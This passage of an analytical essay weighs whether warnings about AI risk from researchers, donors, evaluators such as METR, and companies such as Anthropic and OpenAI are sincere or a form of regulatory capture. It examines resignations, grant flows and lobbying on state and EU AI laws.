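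He has not said how large his grant was. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions, which is plausible for an experienced researcher. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic went public on 19 November. But most of the grant would have paid for work he had not yet done, and everyone who resigns gives up future pay, whereas Kokotajlo risked wealth he had already earned.

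The timing of Coxon's resignation, two months before the first part of his grant was due, is better evidence of his motives than the size of the grant. If the grant was worth $4 million over four years, with an eighth due after six months, he could have waited until November, received $500,000 and then published the same warning. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports him saying that the cost barely affected his decision. It adds that he had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he quit.

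Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November a professor asked why he had not given them up. He agreed that they were "blood money" and answered, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that a few days later he promised to donate their full value to unnamed AI safety organisations.

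For two months he asked for limits on AI while owning shares in OpenAI, which some limits might have helped. He wants Anthropic to refuse to build AI that improves itself, and he thinks only political action will slow the companies down. A slowdown would probably lower the value of his shares unless it worked like a cartel. His promise removes most of this financial interest if he keeps it, though the money would go to the field in which he may look for work.

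He could also return to the industry. He told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and that going back was "not completely out of the question". He has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI and could expect good offers, so his sacrifice may not be permanent.

| | Gave up, or expected to lose | Kept | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A salary at Google, at the age of 75 | Any vested Google shares and a stake in Cohere | Speaks publicly about the risks |
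| Kokotajlo | Vested OpenAI shares, about 85% of his family's wealth | The shares, once OpenAI changed its policy | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
| Coxon | All his Anthropic shares, none of them vested | OpenAI shares, which he has promised to donate | Plans to work for a nonprofit |

Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks such fears are overblown, objects that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds work on the long-term future, though Goertzel says he could not confirm the sum. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry to change it from within and deliberately timed his departure.

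Even Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. If Coxon was afraid of AI before he owned shares, the shares did not cause the fear, so Goertzel's evidence counts against the employee version. That evidence fits the coalition version better, as does how quickly safety nonprofits amplified Coxon's post.

But Coxon's career doesn't look much like a planned infiltration. Hindustan Times confirms he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the risk of AI escaping human control, while at school. Yet he spent nearly all his time at the companies on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and stayed when a friend urged him to stop. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked people in AI safety for advice afterwards.

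### People who agreed and stayed

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post, saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%.

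These men kept their jobs, so they risked less by speaking than they would have given up by resigning. Hubinger also probably had little to fear from his chief executive, Amodei, who said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But someone trying to raise a company's share price would be unlikely to tell the public that their employer has no plan ten weeks before it sells shares.

Staying is not evidence of insincerity, because a worried researcher may believe she can do more good inside a company. Coxon himself suspects he could have done more by staying. For the same reason, a handful of resignations cannot show how many of the thousands who remain share the fear.

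Coxon also said at Stanford that the companies want to go as fast as possible and pay "lip service to slowing down" to stop their employees from leaving en masse. This fits what Curi's sources said about staff pressure at OpenAI, and it counts against the motive version in the same way. But Coxon was a researcher, and he did not claim to have heard this from the executives.

### Warnings that came before the companies

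Alexander's second argument is that if company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, they cannot have invented the warnings to protect those companies. This bears on the motive version much more directly than resignations by junior staff do.

His best example is Amodei. In 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in technology. On 27 October that year he took part in a recorded discussion of strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was already warning that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. He was plainly treating the risk as serious, though discussing MIRI's strategy did not mean that he accepted its whole view.

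By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared that competing developers would neglect safety in an arms race, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate.

That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI developers could form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, whom Alexander quotes from *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "How do we win?"

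This is stronger evidence than the 2013 transcript because it concerns a policy as well as a belief. Nine years before Amodei's 2026 essay, his staff were proposing a similar policy, and a colleague with a keen interest in winning saw no advantage in it. But the account rests on Hedley's memory, and OpenAI would have been a member of the coalition.

Sam Altman's early record is more awkward. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called on governments to regulate it by monitoring companies that worked on it, requiring safeguards and giving research money to groups that complied. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

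OpenAI was not founded until December 2015, so Altman had no AI company to protect when he published the posts that February. But he may already have been thinking of starting a laboratory. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. A rule that speeds up "the good guys" is attractive to anyone who expects to be one of them. Altman also thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts of the posts, so the two men's early warnings are not independent.

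Shane Legg warned about superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, about two years before he co-founded DeepMind. The thesis ends by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". People often quote that remark as an early warning, but DeepMind already existed by then, although it was tiny and sold nothing.

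Alexander claims that these leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies, in many cases before the industry existed. "Exact same" is too strong, because nobody in 2013 was predicting that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year, as Amodei did in September 2026. Legg's thesis did predate the industry, but Amodei's discussion with MIRI did not, since DeepMind was already three years old by then.

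### What early belief leaves open

The timing is still strong evidence against the simplest accusation, that company leaders made up the danger once they had something to sell. Suppose Amodei had a 30% chance of leaving a record like the 2013 transcript if his fear was sincere, and a 2% chance if he invented it later for profit. The likelihood ratio is then 15, so a reader who began 50% confident that he was sincere would become about 94% confident.

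A critic can accept that Amodei has feared AI since 2013 and still accuse him of favouring the remedies that suit Anthropic. The 2013 transcript can't help a reader judge that accusation, because it is equally likely whether the accusation is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). Early belief also doesn't explain why the warnings grew so much louder in 2026. Possible explanations include the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's approaching flotation.

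Belief and interest overlap because people who already thought AI was dangerous started companies in response, and so came to own large parts of the businesses that regulation would affect. Altman argued for OpenAI by saying that AI was dangerous and Google should not be the first to build it. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start a company that they thought would be more careful.

A founder like this can do what is good for his firm with a clear conscience. If he believes the most careful company should stay ahead, he can sincerely see a rule that protects his lead as a safety measure. He may not notice that he would have judged the rule more harshly if a competitor had proposed it.

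Amodei's pledges to give money away make his financial interest a little harder to judge. In 2010, while still a student, he promised to give away 10% of his income for life, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders have since said that they will give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued that 80% at $112 billion at the flotation price, which leaves the founders about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Even if all seven keep their promise, a rule that raised the share price by 5% would be worth $200 million to the average founder. It would also add $5.6 billion to what they could give away, which gives a founder who wants to do good with the money another reason to favor the rule.

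## Donors, nonprofits and evaluators with ties to the companies

Two of Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund many of the nonprofits that warn about AI. This overlap is the best evidence for the coalition version of the capture explanation. Critics who rely on it argue that people who own part of Anthropic paid for the movement that spread the warnings. They can still accept that Coxon and the others who resigned meant what they said.

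### The case against the donors

Tallinn is an Estonian investor who helped to create Skype. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part, according to Amuse on X, the newsletter of the commentator Alexander Muse. (Erickson's column for Townhall says that Moskovitz led the round, apparently by mistake.)

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have a foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, helps them decide what to support. The Next Web reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, though about half of that is for global health charities.

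Critics connect these donors to three events in 2026. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, supported the July letter from company employees. Three advocates shared Coxon's 8 September post within 15 minutes, and at least two of them work for groups that Tallinn funds. Four days later, Amodei named METR, another recipient of Tallinn's money, as an example of the outside evaluators who should work inside AI companies. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

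In a post on X, Bass (2026) proposed a theory based on these links. As Anthropic's value rises, the theory goes, its shareholders' foundations have more to spend on groups that warn about AI. The warnings then help Anthropic sell its models and obtain favourable rules, which raises its value again. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check the post's claims.

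Bass's theory is better than most forms of the capture charge because it doesn't require anyone to lie or conspire. The donors, the advocates and the company can each do what they think is right. But the theory does require that the donors gain when Anthropic does, that the groups they fund promote rules that help Anthropic, and that the campaign would be weaker without the donors' money.

### The grants

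In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn make grants totaling $34.33 million. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of them. Critics mention five of the recipients.

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on other donors | Why critics mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | Its founder, Kokotajlo, shared Coxon's post |
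| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | None | They link it to Peter Wildeford, who shared the post |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 | It supports reporting on AI |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 | Amodei suggested it as an evaluator |
| Encode AI | $516,000 | None | Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, shared the post |

The five grants add up to $5.5 million, or 16% of the total. The third column shows matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too.

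Wildeford's link to the fund is doubtful because he works for the AI Policy Network, which is not on the fund's list. The AI Policy Institute may be connected to the network, but the grant does not establish that. Townhall writes that the first three people to share Coxon's post all run groups funded this way, but the list confirms funding for only two of the groups, and Calvin does not run his. Guidelight is not on the list either.

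Twelve people recommended the grants, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each person and made final adjustments. One recommender was Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and found even Anthropic's best safety practice inadequate. Another was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought the July letter was too mild. MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million, but only $46,000 of that came from Soares's panel.

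### What has become of the shares

Moskovitz says he cannot profit personally from Anthropic. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation," he wrote in a reply that Protos quotes. Forbes had reported that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 0.8% stake would have been worth about $7.7 billion.

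Bass gives the same figure as a minimum, but it is the top of Forbes's range. He also claims that the stake makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion and does not mention Anthropic by name. If the filing predates the transfer and the other assets have kept their value, adding $7.7 billion would make the stake about 43% of the total, which is still a large share for one company.

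Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. This answer is narrow, because Moskovitz and Tuna set up Coefficient's predecessor to give away Good Ventures' money.

The donation makes Moskovitz an unusual bootlegger, since he would not keep the profit. He still has an interest in Anthropic's success, because a rule that raised its share price by 5% would give the foundation up to $386 million more to spend on causes he cares about.

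It is unclear how much Anthropic stock Tallinn still owns or what he plans to do with it. If he has kept his shares for himself, his financial interest is more direct than Moskovitz's, and critics have good reason to ask about it.

A third early investor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, no longer owns a stake in Anthropic. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also gave money to AI safety, invested $500 million in the company before collapsing. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

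### Which came first, the giving or the investment

Tallinn and Moskovitz took up AI safety before they bought shares in Anthropic, so the purchase does not explain how they became interested. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* dates the start of Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy to 2011, a decade before Anthropic's first funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy with them, joined OpenAI's board in 2017.

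Tallinn was giving to an AI company he partly owned before Anthropic existed. Fortune (2020) found that he had given cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and $316,000 in March 2020 to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems. His investment company owned almost 9% of Faculty. These gifts were small compared with the $34 million of 2025, and their dates don't rule out that owning Anthropic shares encouraged him to give more.

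The most likely reason for the overlap is that both men worried about AI before they invested. In 2021 a wealthy person with that worry might well have funded safety research and also invested in the company that promised to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that the overlap had a 90% chance of arising if the donors were after profit and an 80% chance if they were sincere. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so a reader who initially put the probability of a profit motive at 50% would raise it to 53%. The overlap shows that the donors have a conflict of interest, but it is very weak evidence about why they give.

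### What the recipients ask for

Tallinn funds people who attack Anthropic and people who demand an end to its main project, which a donor who wanted to make the company more valuable would presumably avoid. Rules strict enough to satisfy MIRI would stop Anthropic from building the models that investors are paying for. Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project received the largest sum in the table, shared a post that accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

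Critics can answer that extreme demands make Anthropic's own proposals look moderate. That is possible, but they would then need to show that the donors' money supports the moderate proposals. Their best example is Encode, which helped shape California's AI legislation. Anthropic supported one of the resulting laws, Senate Bill 53, so a group that Tallinn funds and a company he invested in were on the same side. But whether the law helped Anthropic depends on what it cost the company and its rivals, and the grant is not evidence about that.

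### The first hour of Coxon's post

Amuse on X reconstructs the evening of 8 September from the work of Parker Thayer, who investigated the accounts involved. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and Coxon posted at 8:04. Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo were the first three people to share the post with a comment, two of them within ten minutes. The fourteenth person, who shared it after about 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic added his support at 9:27. Coxon's post had over 123 million views within a day.

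Somebody had clearly told the Journal in advance. This is normal when a newspaper gets an exclusive, and it does not reveal who arranged it. Coxon says he asked people in AI safety for advice after deciding to leave, so some of them may have known when to look. He told the broadcaster Bret Baier that he had worked with no one, which is hard to reconcile with the Journal's advance notice unless he meant that nobody had directed him.

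Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. He makes the more modest claim, as Sacks does, that an existing network of advocates carried the message to the public. That seems to describe the first half hour accurately. But advocates who had spent years warning about AI would have shared a post like Coxon's whoever paid them, so how quickly they shared it is poor evidence that the money mattered.

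It is also unclear how much difference the three policy specialists made. An exclusive in a national newspaper, a senator who cited the post within 15 hours and a comment from Elon Musk probably reached far more people than they did, but early attention can help a post from an almost unused account to spread. Horpedahl could compare years when Arkansas liquor sellers paid for a campaign with years when they did not, but nobody can observe how Coxon's post would have spread without Encode.

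Thayer also sampled 3,500 accounts that reposted the message and found that 76% were foreign, according to Townhall. This figure means little without a comparison to the usual foreign share for posts that go viral worldwide, and it has no bearing on Tallinn or Moskovitz.

### How independent METR is

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team and turned it into a separate organisation in 2023. METR raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

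In reply to the charge of dependence, METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. It was less strict about employees in an earlier appeal for funds, when Barnes was open to gifts from individuals as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of the budget. The companies still give METR free use of their models.

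METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy also funds METR. Open Philanthropy is not on METR's donor list, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors. Tallinn's 2025 grant would equal less than 1% of the $71 million even if METR collected the full matching pledge.

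Bass claims that METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic because its donors own the shares. A rough calculation with invented percentages suggests that this incentive is weak. Suppose a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 2%. A $7.7 billion stake would lose $154 million. If the foundation holding that stake spent a tenth of its assets each year and 1% of that reached METR, METR would lose $154,000 a year. If Anthropic went bankrupt, METR would lose $7.7 million a year, which would hurt but would not close it. Both losses would be larger if METR relied more on this money than the example assumes.

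Personal ties are a more serious problem. Karnofsky used to advise METR without pay. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He now works at Anthropic and is no longer affiliated with METR. While he was an adviser, his household stood to gain or lose a great deal of money from a company that METR was evaluating, even though his role was unpaid.

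*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes another disclosure, in which METR says some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR's website names 25 technical staff, while Anthropic employs about 5,300 people and is only one of several companies that METR evaluates. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss the people who oversee it. This objection is stronger than Bass's, because METR could replace a lost donor more easily than lost access to Anthropic's unreleased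 models. Amodei has asked governments to make such access compulsory, which would largely answer the objection if a law also protected the evaluators from dismissal.

METR has still publicly questioned Anthropic's claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

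A clearer disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

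An evaluator on Anthropic's payroll would have had little reason to draw attention to this finding, which embarrassed the company. But METR's finding also supported the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, whose first reason for slowing the industry down is faster progress. It therefore fits the coalition version better than it fits Bass's talk of payrolls.

The dispute also shows why a conflict of interest and a false claim call for different responses. METR's ties to Anthropic do not affect whether 1.97 was rounded correctly, and anyone with the private report could check the calculation. The ties matter because most readers cannot check it and have to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic has kept from them. Those readers need to know about the ties and would benefit from a second evaluator with different ones.

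Other evaluators have different conflicts. Apollo Research generally charges the companies it works for the market rate, but refuses payment that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is correct, Accenture has a far more direct reason to please Anthropic than METR does, yet the critics have focused on METR.

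### Ties among the opponents of regulation

Opponents of AI rules, such as Andreessen, Sacks and Meta, have financial interests too. These are at least as direct as Moskovitz's, since a venture capitalist keeps his share of the profit. A full comparison would also need to cover who funds the think tanks that argue against regulation and what those donors own. Tallinn's fund publishes its grants, which makes his ties easier to attack than those of a donor who publishes nothing.

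The known sums do not suggest that only safety advocates have large donors. OpenAI's president decided not to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group, an amount equal to almost three-quarters of all that Tallinn's fund recommended giving in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on the condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

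Staff donations are much smaller. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted just over $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, some of it for candidates who want stricter rules. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave a little over $300,000.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

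The donors' ties to Anthropic were fairly limited in 2025 but are likely to grow. According to Fortune (2026), the company's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, which the company says it will match. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the money to pass through it.

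Berger told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient was giving away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune long before Anthropic had money to give. But staff have moved from one to the other. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its team have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

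Donors who own Anthropic shares could affect the field without punishing anyone. If most of them preferred groups that shared their view of the company, those groups would grow and its harsher critics would not. Some employees might fund the critics anyway, and enough independent donors could replace the missing funding.

METR bans gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This offers only partial protection, because an employee could still give to a pooled fund that later chose independently to support METR.

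## What the companies have asked for, and what they have done at their own cost

The companies decide for themselves which laws to support, so their lobbying tests the motive version of the capture explanation more directly than donors' funding of campaigns does. If company leaders warn of catastrophe to obtain rules that hurt their rivals, they should push for such rules when a legislature is ready to pass them.

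### Altman's licence and the European AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for something close to the barrier that critics describe. He said the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Developers would also have to test their models before release, let outsiders test them and publish the results. When Altman was asked which rules he would write himself, his first proposal was a new agency that could grant and revoke licences.

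Altman's call for licensing is the best evidence for OpenAI's critics, because licensing kept newcomers out of trucking for years. But he named no threshold for requiring a licence, and he told the same hearing that a new law should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A licence for only the largest models would not have affected most start-ups. It would have mattered most to a company about to reach the frontier, which would have needed an official's permission just as it became a serious rival.

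Two years later he had stopped asking for the licence. Fortune (2025) called his May 2025 testimony "worlds away" from his earlier testimony. He told senators that America should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". OpenAI had far more business to protect by then, so the motive version predicts that he would want the licence more. He may have dropped the idea because the new administration disliked regulation and would never have agreed to it.

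Before Altman's first hearing, OpenAI was already lobbying for weaker regulation in Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) cites documents showing that the company tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. In 2022 it repeatedly told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). That label brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Those duties would have been harder for a small developer to meet than for OpenAI, so a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs had a reason to accept them.

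*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) records that Google asked the EU to exempt all open-source software from the Act, and that the final text exempts most of it. The request was in Google's interest, because it publishes a lot of open-source software. But an incumbent trying to shut out open competitors would be expected to ask for the opposite.

### State bills and their thresholds

American states have since passed more specific laws. Most apply only above a certain size, measured by the number of calculations used to train a model, the cost of training or the developer's revenue.

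| Proposal | Size threshold | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | A level of capability that he did not specify | OpenAI proposed it | Congress never adopted it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations, for the strictest duties on general-purpose models | OpenAI resisted the "high risk" label; Google wanted open-source software exempt | Law since 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ calculations and a training cost above $100 million | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then gave cautious support | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
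| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties start at $500 million of yearly revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead | Governor signed it in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | At first $100 million of computing costs; in the final version, close to SB 53's | Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised an early version; both companies welcomed the final one | Governor signed it in 2025 |

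SB 1047 is the most useful test of these because it would have put real constraints on frontier companies. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and pay for a yearly outside audit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that large parts of the technology industry fought the bill as hard as they could, even though it covered a very narrow class of advanced models.

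OpenAI was among the opponents, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that safety rules should come from Congress. The bill would have required independent audits. A year earlier, at the 2023 hearing, Altman had called such audits "very important", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

Anthropic's position was less clear. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Yew and Judge quote his argument that the immaturity of AI testing science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Getting the bill softened and then more or less supporting it fits the form of the motive version in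 which a company expects regulation and tries to get the mildest kind.

SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic already published such a framework, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill, and the law forced competitors to do what Anthropic was already doing.

In June 2025, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that New York's RAISE Act could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor violations, and that this put smaller companies at risk. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Clark would be unlikely to have raised this objection if Anthropic had wanted a law that crushed start-ups, although it was also a convenient argument for lower fines. The governor lowered the fines before she signed the bill.

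The companies also disagreed about whether states should make these laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the growing number of state rules. Three months later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years, arguing that it was too blunt and offered no national standard in their place. The suspension would have freed Anthropic from the state rules too, so its opposition is evidence against the idea that it was seeking weak regulation by any available route.

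### What a threshold leaves for an incumbent to gain

An incumbent gains from a rule only if the rule protects more profit from rivals than it costs in compliance and delay. A start-up with revenue of $50 million is exempt from SB 53's main duties, so the law doesn't raise its costs and no larger company gains at its expense. To this extent, Amodei is right that the rules Anthropic backs spare small firms.

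A company near the threshold is in a different position because compliance takes a larger share of its revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of revenue from a developer that has just reached $500 million and 0.05% from one with $20 billion. The smaller company's share would be 40 times as large. But a company will seldom go bankrupt over 2% of its revenue, and the large company has to pay $10 million as well. If the smaller one raised its prices and lost $5 million of profit to the large one, the large one would still be $5 million worse off, and would need to gain as much from a second such rival to break even.

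A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations per training run will also cover more newcomers over time, because better chips make a run of that size cheaper every year. A revenue threshold exempts them for longer, because it applies to a company only once it has a lot of customers.

Makers of open-weight models are more exposed to liability. SB 1047 would have held a developer partly responsible for copies that other people had modified, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on retraining. Meta could not have recalled a model once people had downloaded it. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for "discrete open-source exceptions throughout the bill".

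SB 1047 therefore supports the effect version in one respect. It would have favoured closed models over open ones, even though it left small developers alone. But OpenAI, which sold access to closed models and stood to gain from this difference, opposed the bill. SB 53 treats open and closed developers more equally, since publishing a safety framework is no harder for a company that also publishes its model.

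### Certificates, auditors and liability

Three other state bills deal mostly with oversight and disclosure. The simplest is Illinois's SB 315, a transparency bill that OpenAI supported. A company that already has lawyers and a safety team can usually comply with transparency rules cheaply, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of either sacrifice or greed.

California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, so there is no size threshold. Certified developers would get a legal defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. This defence would be worth most to companies with many customers, because they could otherwise face many claims. The bill could therefore help large firms without imposing any cost on small ones, and the public would lose if certifiers approved unsafe models. Critics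 who worry about liability have more reason to object to a law like this than to SB 53.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a similar exchange of certification for protection from lawsuits. Ball preferred private bodies because he thought a central regulator would become a chokepoint, where any interest group could lobby to slow AI down. In a footnote, he observed that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats".

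If Ball is right about the industry's history, a campaign for new barriers would be unusual for it. But bending existing rules to a firm's advantage is also a form of capture, and Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger than the companies he had in mind. Ball made the observation before he joined OpenAI, so his pay there doesn't explain it.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, also from California, would require the auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. A company hoping to choose a friendly auditor would have reason to dislike the bill, which partly answers David Karpf's fear that AI companies will design their own supervision.

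### Money in elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm together gave it $50 million.

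These gifts are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's leaders want strict rules as a barrier to entry. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity, but the motive version is about leaders' personal motives. Charlie Blaettler, whose group Guardrails Alliance exists to oppose Leading the Future, accuses some industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation" because the public wants it. On his account, their public statements are insincere, but their hidden aim is weak regulation.

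Andreessen's firm has also invested in OpenAI. A law that protected the leading companies would raise the value of that stake and lower the value of many of the firm's start-ups. The firm's donations suggest that it expects to lose more from regulation than it gains, or that its partners oppose regulation on principle.

Brockman later abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". His decision is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation, because he was responding partly to pressure from staff. He had also already paid the first $25 million, as Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) pointed out.

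Anthropic gave its $40 million to the other side, Public First Action, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for research and advertising can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. According to Common Dreams, The New York Times found that Public First Action and Leading the Future had together spent $52.6 million on safe seats, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

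Anthropic's political spending fits the usual charge of regulatory capture better than any other, because a frontier company is paying people to campaign for AI safeguards. But the spending would count as attempted capture only if the safeguards benefited Anthropic at the public's expense, and the laws it has endorsed so far give it just a small advantage.

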